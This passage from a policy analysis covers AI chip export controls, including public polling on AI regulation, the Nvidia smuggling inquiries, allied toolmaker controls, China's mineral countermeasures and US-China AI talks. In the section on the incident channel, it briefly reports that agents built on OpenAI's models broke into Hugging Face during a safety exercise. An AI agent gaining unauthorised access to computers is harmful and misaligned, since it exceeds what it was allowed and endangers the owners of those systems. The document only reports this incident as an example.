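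These short-term losses would fade as builders, engineers and electricity moved to other projects. A halt of a year or two would postpone most of AI's benefits. If the halt lasted for decades, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow, people who died in the meantime would never receive them.

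## Keeping the public's trust

Limits on AI cost people money and deny them some of the technology's benefits, so a government needs voters to accept the limits if it wants to keep them for years. Discussions of polls often confuse three questions: whether people want AI restricted, whether they trust the body that would restrict it, and whether they trust AI systems themselves.

Many Americans want more regulation of data centres from a government they don't trust. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026. In the survey, 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 59% did not trust the national government at all to do what is best for society on the issue. At least 37% of respondents (78 + 59 − 100) must therefore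 have held both views.

### Support for restricting AI

In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if that slowed progress, while 9% preferred speed. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, note that Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The word "maintain" also suggests rules that already exist, so the result is weak evidence of support for a new restriction.

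Support for regulation seems to have grown since then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure in the October survey was 76%, though differences between the two surveys could explain part of the rise. Better evidence comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that tracked support for more regulation over time. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a rise from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026.

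Fewer Americans give high importance to competing with China than to keeping AI under human control. In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Similarly, 43% of the 3,488 adults in a June survey thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

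These answers suggest that limiting dangerous AI has broader appeal than beating a rival, but people can easily endorse human control when the question mentions no downside. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter regulation that might let China take the lead. A majority still preferred stricter regulation, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

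In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many people must have backed both, so they may want AI slowed without having decided how.

Three other polls asked about keeping technology from China: Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided*, American Compass' *AI and China Survey* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026).

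| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, April 2025 | Approve or disapprove of policies "that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI" | 40% approve, 17% disapprove, 44% neither |
| American Compass | 1,000 registered voters, May 2026 | Sell AI chips to China or prohibit sales; then a second choice that includes selling only older chips | 58% no sales, 33% less advanced chips only, 9% the most advanced |
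| AI Policy Institute | 1,023 likely voters, June 2026 | Support or oppose the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to "add checks and report signs" of diversion | 60% support, 15% oppose, 24% not sure |

The AI Policy Institute described the bill by its purpose and gave no argument against it. It described the AI Overwatch Act the same way, as a bill to "strengthen congressional oversight", and 66% supported it. American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, but it gave respondents arguments for both sides, which makes the 58% more informative. However, it did not let them answer that they were unsure. Verasight's result suggests that many people have no firm view, although Verasight asked a year earlier and about technology in general.

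Support for a ban may also weaken when the ban conflicts with other goals. In the American Compass survey, 66% wanted President Trump to seek a deal with China that would increase economic cooperation, and only 12% wanted a harder line. Even among respondents most hostile to China, 55% preferred a deal. None of the three questions mentioned rented computing power or a limit on training runs, so the answers are weak evidence about public support for the newest controls or for a treaty.

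### Trust in the enforcer

In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Outside the United States, it surveyed 28,333 adults between January and April, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The table gives the median country's result. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) provides the figures for people's own countries, and *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) provides the others.

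| Regulator | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI and 47% did not, while 43% trusted the European Union to do so. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a lower figure for Americans' trust in their own government, 31%, which dev.ua reports as the lowest of any country surveyed. That figure must come from a different survey, because only 22% of Greeks trusted their government in Pew's.

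Americans are more willing to trust independent experts than the government or AI companies to oversee AI. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry. A new federal agency got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of these. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it.

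Independent experts could check how well officials enforce export controls, though only officials can seize chips or bring charges.

### Trust in AI systems

Researchers from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly and 70% thought regulation was necessary (The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*).

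In 2025, Gallup asked a narrower question, whether people trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. Only 2% trusted it fully, and 29% somewhat. Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026 and found that trust was low and largely unchanged, even though more people considered themselves knowledgeable about AI (*SCSP American Priorities for AI*, 2026). In a separate series, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

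Compute controls can do little directly about this kind of distrust, because licensing a developer's chips doesn't change the answers its chatbot gives.

### Whether enforcement raises trust

Supporters of regulation often argue that people will trust AI more if it is regulated. KPMG's surveys give this some support. iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* reports that the 2023 edition attributed Australians' low trust in AI largely to a perceived lack of safeguards. In the 2025 study, only 43% of people worldwide thought current regulation was adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. But these results only link one opinion to another, and someone who already trusts AI will probably also think the safeguards are good enough.

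In Gallup's 2025 survey, 30% of people who wanted to maintain safety rules trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who preferred faster development. This doesn't necessarily mean that rules reduce trust, since people who already distrust AI have more reason to want rules.

Trust in regulators also depends on attitudes that have little to do with enforcement. Poushter and colleagues found that in most countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. A few months after a Republican president took office in the United States, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI. In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI had more trust in their country's ability to regulate it.

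The European Union offers a rough comparison. In Pew's survey, about seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with about four in ten in Greece and Italy. The EU's AI Act can't itself explain that difference, because it applies in all four countries. Pew also finished its interviews before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so people were judging the EU more on its reputation than on its enforcement of those duties.

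All this evidence is correlational. To test cause and effect, researchers could tell a random half of their respondents about a real prosecution and then ask everyone the same questions about trust. The result is hard to predict, because experiments on policing have had mixed results. In a trial in Queensland, Australia, some officers at roadside breath tests followed a script that explained the reason for the stop and invited questions, and drivers thought better of the police afterwards. A similar trial in Scotland found no such improvement. Both trials tested how officers treated people, which may affect trust differently from how many offenders they catch.

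### What the Nvidia inquiries show

In the autumn of 2026, Americans saw a very visible example of alleged enforcement failure when Commerce Department insiders accused their leaders of obstructing chip-smuggling investigations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denies this. On 3 December, Jensen Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

Pollsters finished all the surveys above before the scandal broke in November, so they don't measure its effect, but they do provide a baseline. If the University of Southern California's researchers repeated their October questions, they could see whether the share of people with no trust at all in the government had risen above 59%.

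Congress's response is evidence about politicians rather than the public. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His committee agreed to subpoena Lutnick if he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to stol.it's *Trump signalisiert Grenzen für Unterstützung von Nvidia-Boss*. The Korea Times reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' House leader, promised to work to keep the chip bills in the defence bill.

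Lawmakers responded to the apparent failure by asking for stricter controls and more power over Commerce. Voters might likewise lose faith in the enforcer but still want the rules. The scandal was not the only reason the chip bills advanced, though. Sponsors had introduced them long before it, the Democrats had just won control of Congress, and the bills were included in the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wanted the military spending (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

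### Lobbying and independent audit

A control can lose public trust even when it works, if people suspect that the companies it restricts helped to write it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported in December that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia draft conditions for exporting advanced AI chips. Nvidia then collected the views of Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and its general counsel used a conference call to pass on the changes they wanted. According to stol.it, it is unclear whether the department accepted any. A spokesman said the department routinely discusses planned conditions with applicants.

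Such discussions can help officials learn whether a condition is practical, but the public learned of this one only through a congressional investigation. Huang also confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, some months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China, according to Darik News' *Шефът на Nvidia призна пред Сената на САЩ за контрабанда на чипове*. Trump's financial disclosures show Nvidia shares worth millions of dollars. The White House says outside institutions manage them independently and denies any conflict of interest. The timing of the donation doesn't prove a favour, but outsiders can't easily rule one out.

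One safeguard is to publish a record of each meeting between officials and companies about a pending rule or licence, including the changes the companies requested. Another is an independent audit of decisions. With only 50 or 60 investigations in dispute, an auditor could read every file. The Commerce Department has an inspector general, but a president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen across the government in January 2025. An administration would have a harder time influencing the Government Accountability Office, because it works for Congress.

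### Secrecy and published licensing data

The Export Control Reform Act generally requires the Commerce Department to keep licence applications confidential. Companies have a fair reason to want this, since an application can reveal their customers and prices to competitors. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The H200 approvals, for instance, stayed out of public view for months.

Secrecy can weaken enforcement too. Nvidia's general counsel conceded that the company may not have told its customers in Southeast Asia about its internal ban on sales to Megaspeed. Those customers could have kept supplying Megaspeed without knowing about the ban.

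Each quarter, Commerce could publish how many chips of each type it approved or refused for each country and how long it took, without naming buyers. Britain already publishes quarterly statistics on its export licences, including refusals. Totals would not have revealed some buyers' reported ties to blacklisted companies or military suppliers, so Congress or an auditor would still need to see the individual files.

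### Reversals and the right to appeal

In 2025 the government restricted the H20 on security grounds, and four months later it sought a share of the chip's sales revenue. A voter who followed both decisions could reasonably doubt that the first was about security.

Officials sometimes need to change a rule quickly, and they may have good reasons to relax one. Sudden changes would be easier to accept if officials had to state the harm each rule was meant to prevent and explain what had changed before they reversed it. An urgent rule could take effect at once but expire after a fixed period unless the agency responded to public comments and renewed it.

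Companies also need a way to challenge a decision about them. An exporter that is refused a licence can appeal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who heads the export bureau. An independent panel with access to classified evidence would be more credible, but it would take longer. The refusal should stand during the appeal, because chips are hard to recover after they have shipped.

### Monitoring and narrow thresholds

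Current US controls focus on exporters and foreign data centres, so they involve little monitoring of ordinary Americans. A cap on training would involve much more. In a February 2026 poll, ITIF's *调查:大多数美国人认为应该允许科技公司设定人工智能限制*, 70 per cent of respondents agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. This is indirect evidence of how people might react to a cap, because the question was about the government using AI to watch people, not about monitoring how people use AI.

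The most direct protection is a threshold high enough to exempt most users. A university laboratory running one server of eight H100s at 40% of its top speed would reach 10²² FLOP, the monitoring threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about 37 days. It would take a century to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But the higher threshold also misses small models that could be dangerous.

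Where monitoring is necessary, regulators can limit what they collect. A cloud company's billing records show how many chips a customer used without revealing the customer's data or code. The law could require a warrant for anything more detailed, set a date for deleting the records, and forbid other agencies from using them for unrelated purposes.

Lawful customers also need protection from false alarms. In the earlier example of a workload classifier, more than two-thirds of the alarms were false. If an alarm automatically cut off a customer's access, most of the customers who lost it would have done nothing wrong. A regulator could instead ask the customer for an explanation and allow an appeal before imposing any penalty.

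## Keeping allies and bargaining with rivals

The United States can't keep advanced chips from China without help. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make machines that Chinese factories need to produce AI chips. Governments in countries that buy American chips can either stop those chips from being diverted to China or ignore it. China can retaliate, because it refines most of the gallium and rare earths that American manufacturers use in electronics and magnets.

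### Why toolmakers' governments matter

A chip factory uses hundreds of machines to print, etch, coat and inspect silicon wafers, and several companies compete to supply the machines for many of these steps. If US officials stop Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, the factory may be able to buy a similar one from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Lam, an American company, then loses the sale, and China still gets an etching machine.

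Buyers have much less choice of printing machines. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon make the previous type, immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a thin film of water. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses immersion machines for its 7-nanometre chips, exposing the same layer of the chip several times to get finer lines. No American company makes either type, so to block sales the United States needs either the Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse them or a legal claim over machines made in those countries.

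The machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese plants that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, even for machines they could no longer sell to those plants.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The Dutch government has withheld permission to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, after American pressure. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers, then negotiated with its allies. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began to require them for its more advanced immersion machines in September. American companies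 therefore faced restrictions for nine to eleven months that their Japanese and Dutch competitors did not.

In October 2023 the United States went further by directly restricting sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government took over licensing for those models, which changed little for the buyers. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made tools but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. American officials slowly got allies to adopt controls by threatening to regulate their exports and holding back if the allies did so themselves.

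The rise in foreign toolmakers' sales to China is weak evidence that differences in the rules helped them take American business, though supporters of tougher rules often cite it as proof. Tokyo Electron made nearly half its sales in China in the spring of 2024, and China's share of ASML's sales also rose steeply. But Applied Materials, an American company, made more than 40% of its sales there at about the same time. Chinese factories were buying unrestricted machines from American and foreign companies alike.

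### The Match Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or Match Act, would give allies a deadline. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two restrictions in the version then before Congress:

- a ban on selling immersion machines to anyone in China;
- a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts and servicing at any plant owned by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

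The second restriction would cover whole companies because a manufacturer can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains. It would also cover new subsidiaries automatically, whereas Commerce now has to identify them one by one.

US officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and plants, and 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If diplomacy fails and more delay would materially harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself. If the president signed that version on 31 December 2026, the 150 days for diplomacy would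 end on 30 May 2027, and a full extension would end on 28 August.

ASML could not easily ignore such an order. Its machines contain American technology, including light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the bill. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was focused on stopping it. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that another country would not dictate Dutch policy (IBC World News' *Netherlands opposes US chip export control bill*). Germany has also objected.

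Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes an analysis by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington research organisation, which traces the dispute to different fears. Europeans see Russia as their main security problem and suspect that Washington is too soft on it, so they have less reason to accept losses to support an American policy on China.

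The Dutch politician Bart Groothuis complains of a double standard, because the United States allows some AI chip sales to China while trying to block sales of European chipmaking machines. There is a security argument for treating the two differently, since a chip provides limited computing power for a few years, while a machine can help make new chips for decades. But the policy lets Nvidia keep some of its Chinese revenue while ASML loses more of its own, so the complaint about who bears the cost is fair. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in making this argument, though Nvidia's experience with Huawei gives it some support.

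Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the measure in the defence bill, Eastland reported, but it had not yet become law. The Korea Times reported that the White House had commented on technical details without endorsing the measure. The change that lets ASML apply for permission to service restricted machines may make little difference. Under the Senate version, Zhang reports, officials were to deny such requests for designated plants, and most applications will fail if the final text keeps that policy.

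ChinaTalk notes that the act would also stop a future president from single-handedly loosening the existing controls on chipmaking equipment. That could reassure allies, who would otherwise risk giving up sales to China and then seeing the US reverse its policy.

### Customers in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the tier with quotas. A company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Germany but not for one across the border in Poland. The European Commission expressed concern on the day of publication and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits also served American interests. Polish ministers also protested. Microsoft, which wanted to build data centres in many of the countries with quotas, warned that the rule would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers.

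Few middle-tier governments could have switched quickly to Chinese chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. These governments therefore had more reason to bargain with Washington than to turn to China.

The United Arab Emirates did best. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. G42 had other options for its networks, but it made this substantial concession to get chips for its AI, which it could not get elsewhere. After the Trump administration abandoned the quotas, the two governments announced plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year,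 ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it over three years.

Malaysia and Singapore both cooperated with American controls but still became subject to the licence requirement of November 2026. In July 2025 Malaysia had begun to require permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. Singapore's ministers said their country had no duty to enforce another state's unilateral controls but would not let companies use it to evade them, and its prosecutors brought the server case described earlier. A government has less reason to cooperate if doing so doesn't spare its country from new restrictions. Officials are supposed to consider a host country's cooperation when they review each licence under the rule, which partly addresses this problem, but a local company still has to wait for a licence.

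### Losing access to a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied controls to models as well as hardware when it issued a directive requiring licences for foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models. Access stopped for everyone, including Americans, before it resumed.

A control on users is hard to apply selectively. A company that offers a model over the internet can block foreign addresses, but it can't readily tell whether an American account belongs to a foreign firm, or whether an American customer's staff abroad are using it. If one mistake might break export law, the company's safest course can be to shut down the service for everyone until it has worked out which customers it may serve.

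Governments that rely on American AI face a different risk here than from a chip ban. Chips in a data centre in Warsaw or São Paulo keep working after Washington stops issuing licences, but access to a model on an American company's servers can end within hours. A country can protect itself by owning chips and running open-weight models on them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, though, so controls on American AI may lead friendly governments to use those instead.

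### Whether controls drive national AI spending

Governments have invested heavily in "sovereign AI", meaning data centres and models they control. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion in revenue from such projects that financial year, over twice as much as the year before.

American restrictions were probably not the main cause of this. India approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI mission in March 2024, and Canada announced C$2 billion for computing power the following month, both before the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025, four weeks after the rule, but also three weeks after OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion in the United States. In February France also announced €109 billion of mostly private investment, although it was in the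 rule's most favoured tier. If fear of quotas had been the main cause, France should have planned less than Poland, which faced quotas.

Controls probably matter more to how governments spend the money. A government that worries about losing access will prefer local ownership and open-weight models to a contract with an American cloud company, but it will still usually buy Nvidia chips. National ownership therefore protects a country against a sudden cut-off but leaves it dependent on US licences whenever it needs to expand or replace its hardware.

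### China's countermeasures

China responded to the early chip controls mostly with complaints and a ban on some uses of chips made by Micron, an American memory company. In the summer of 2023 it began restricting mineral exports. China makes about 98% of the world's primary gallium, which is used in radar and fast power electronics, and more than half of its refined germanium, which is used in night-vision lenses and optical fibre. It also refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors, missiles and disk drives.

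| US or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| June 2023: the Netherlands publishes its controls on immersion machines | July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium |
| 17 October 2023: tighter chip limits | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite |
| 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 more listings on the Entity List | 3 December 2024: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
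| April 2025: broad new tariffs | April 2025: licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: the Entity List extends to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties | 9 October 2025: licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods that contain small amounts of Chinese ones |

The dates don't prove that each Chinese step was a reply to the one beside it. Officials need months to prepare an export rule, and China imposed the rare-earth controls of April 2025 in response to tariffs rather than chip controls. The December 2024 steps, however, came one day apart, which leaves little doubt that China's was a reply.

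China's October 2025 rule borrowed the idea behind the US foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made abroad with US technology. China's rule would have covered magnets or machines made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. It would also have required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make advanced chips.

The effects were large compared with the trade involved. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024. After China began to require licences, its exports of rare-earth magnets to all countries fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. Exports recovered to more than 5,500 tonnes in July, after Chinese officials began approving licences. The price of germanium in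 Europe rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025.

The ban on gallium and germanium did less damage overall. The US Geological Survey had estimated in 2024 that a complete ban would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%.

China also has a diversion problem. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the whole of the previous three years, according to customs data that Reuters examined. Some of it had probably come from China. Minerals are easier to smuggle than chips in one respect, because refined metal has no serial number.

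Restrictions on mineral exports encourage buyers to develop alternatives, just as chip controls do. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so China's advantage should last through at least the next few rounds of bargaining.

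### What each side gave up

The United States first traded a chip control for minerals in the summer of 2025. It stopped exports of chip-design software to China in May, then allowed them again in July as part of a deal that also covered rare earths. When the administration then reversed its block on the H20 chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had included the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets".

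Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a wider truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended for a year | The ownership extension of the Entity List; port fees on Chinese ships | The October 2025 rare-earth controls; the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States; its own port fees |
| Other concessions | Cut one tariff on Chinese goods from 20% to 10% | Promised to buy American soybeans |
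| Kept in force | Limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Licences for the seven rare earths restricted in April 2025 |

The United States suspended its ownership extension and China suspended its October rare-earth controls, both of which had been announced only weeks before. Neither government gave up much, because both measures were so new. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was a larger concession, because the ban had been in force for almost eleven months. Each side learned from the exchange that a new restriction can be useful mainly as something to trade away.

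At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also kept working on a plan to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". The truce runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

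The truce already faces new strain. The day after Commerce announced its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. The rule took effect two days later. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also named the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington as threats. If the defence bill becomes law with all three chip measures before 10 January, Beijing will have to decide only weeks later whether to extend the truce.

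### The 2026 talks on AI

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would begin talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This aim suits both governments because a criminal group with a powerful hacking model could attack either country.

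Employees of AI companies also pressed for a slower pace in a 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. American companies have a stronger reason to accept a slowdown if Chinese companies do too, but neither the American companies nor their staff can arrange that.

China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session. The presidents then announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents.

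ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese text refers to AI. Neither mentions computing power, chips or limits on training.

An incident channel needs rules about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models recently did this when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold and assign technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution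 says anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons should go quickly to the two countries' leaders.

In a speech in New York shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he also hoped the two countries would exchange standards for testing models (iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)). Gilad Abiri made a similar proposal in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine *Caixin*. He argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

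Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented computing power took effect. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the position Xi and President Biden took in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement is known mainly from Bessent's account, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

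Officials had scheduled the dialogue's next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*. Neither government appears to have published any result by early December. The talks have so far produced a promise to communicate and a shared statement about weapons, neither of which requires a government to let inspectors into its data centres.

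### The case for leverage

Some supporters of chip controls see them as a way to reach international agreements. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that democracies restrict their adversaries' access to chips, gain a clear lead in AI, and then offer to share its benefits with countries that accept their terms. Under Belfield's plan for an international agency, countries could similarly import chips only if they accepted inspection.

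Controls can also give inspectors a starting point. If a country's computing power comes from a few foreign suppliers, their sales records show roughly how many chips it has, and an agreement can require location checks on new ones.

The Emirates' deal with Microsoft shows that customers will make concessions for chips. China has been harder to influence. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own supply, and a government that is turning chips away won't concede much for permission to buy them. The newest chips might be worth more to Beijing, but Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, which gives China a reason to wait.

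To use a control as leverage, a government must also be able to relax it in return for something. The AI Overwatch Act would weaken that ability while its ban lasts, because only Congress could end the ban early. That limit makes sense if the aim is to deny China computing power, but a president seeking an agreement would need the authority to offer chips in exchange for inspections.

The Trump administration has not so far traded chips for AI safety concessions. It relaxed controls to get magnets, revenue and a calmer summit. Asked before the Shenzhen meeting about disagreements over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". Nobody has tested whether China would accept inspections in exchange for chips, because no American government has publicly made the offer.

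Nvidia's records are also becoming less useful for verification, because they can't help inspectors count Huawei's chips. Inspectors would need records from SMIC and Huawei, and only Beijing can make those companies provide them. Selling China more American chips with location checks would make its computing power easier to count but would also increase it.

### The case that controls look like containment

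Chinese officials have connected chip controls with American proposals on AI safety. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip limits, opposed using technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' development. After the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Beijing said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions on its AI industry. In 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued in the *South China Morning Post* that cooperation on AI safety had to rise above geopolitical interference.

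Amodei's proposal partly supports these suspicions. It aims to leave adversaries so far behind that they agree to stop competing with democracies in return for a share of the benefits. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a demand to accept permanent inferiority, whatever Amodei says about safety. A cap on training would look similar if it took effect while American companies had many times more chips than Chinese ones.

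This fear has a nuclear precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because inspections would have started while only the Americans knew how to build a bomb. The two countries agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But many weaker states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for access to civilian technology and a promise of disarmament.

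Chris McGuire, who supports strict controls, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. On his view, a wider lead might make Beijing more willing to negotiate. The Soviet example suggests it might instead make Beijing work harder to catch up before negotiating.

China has remained willing to talk about AI after new restrictions, which suggests that controls have not convinced it that all safety talk is a trick. Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks in November 2023, a month after the United States tightened its limits, and Xi raised AI safety with Trump three days after Commerce announced the November 2026 rule. Some influential Chinese experts also take the danger seriously on its merits. In March 2024, Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western researchers in Beijing in calling for limits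 on AI that copies itself or helps to build weapons.

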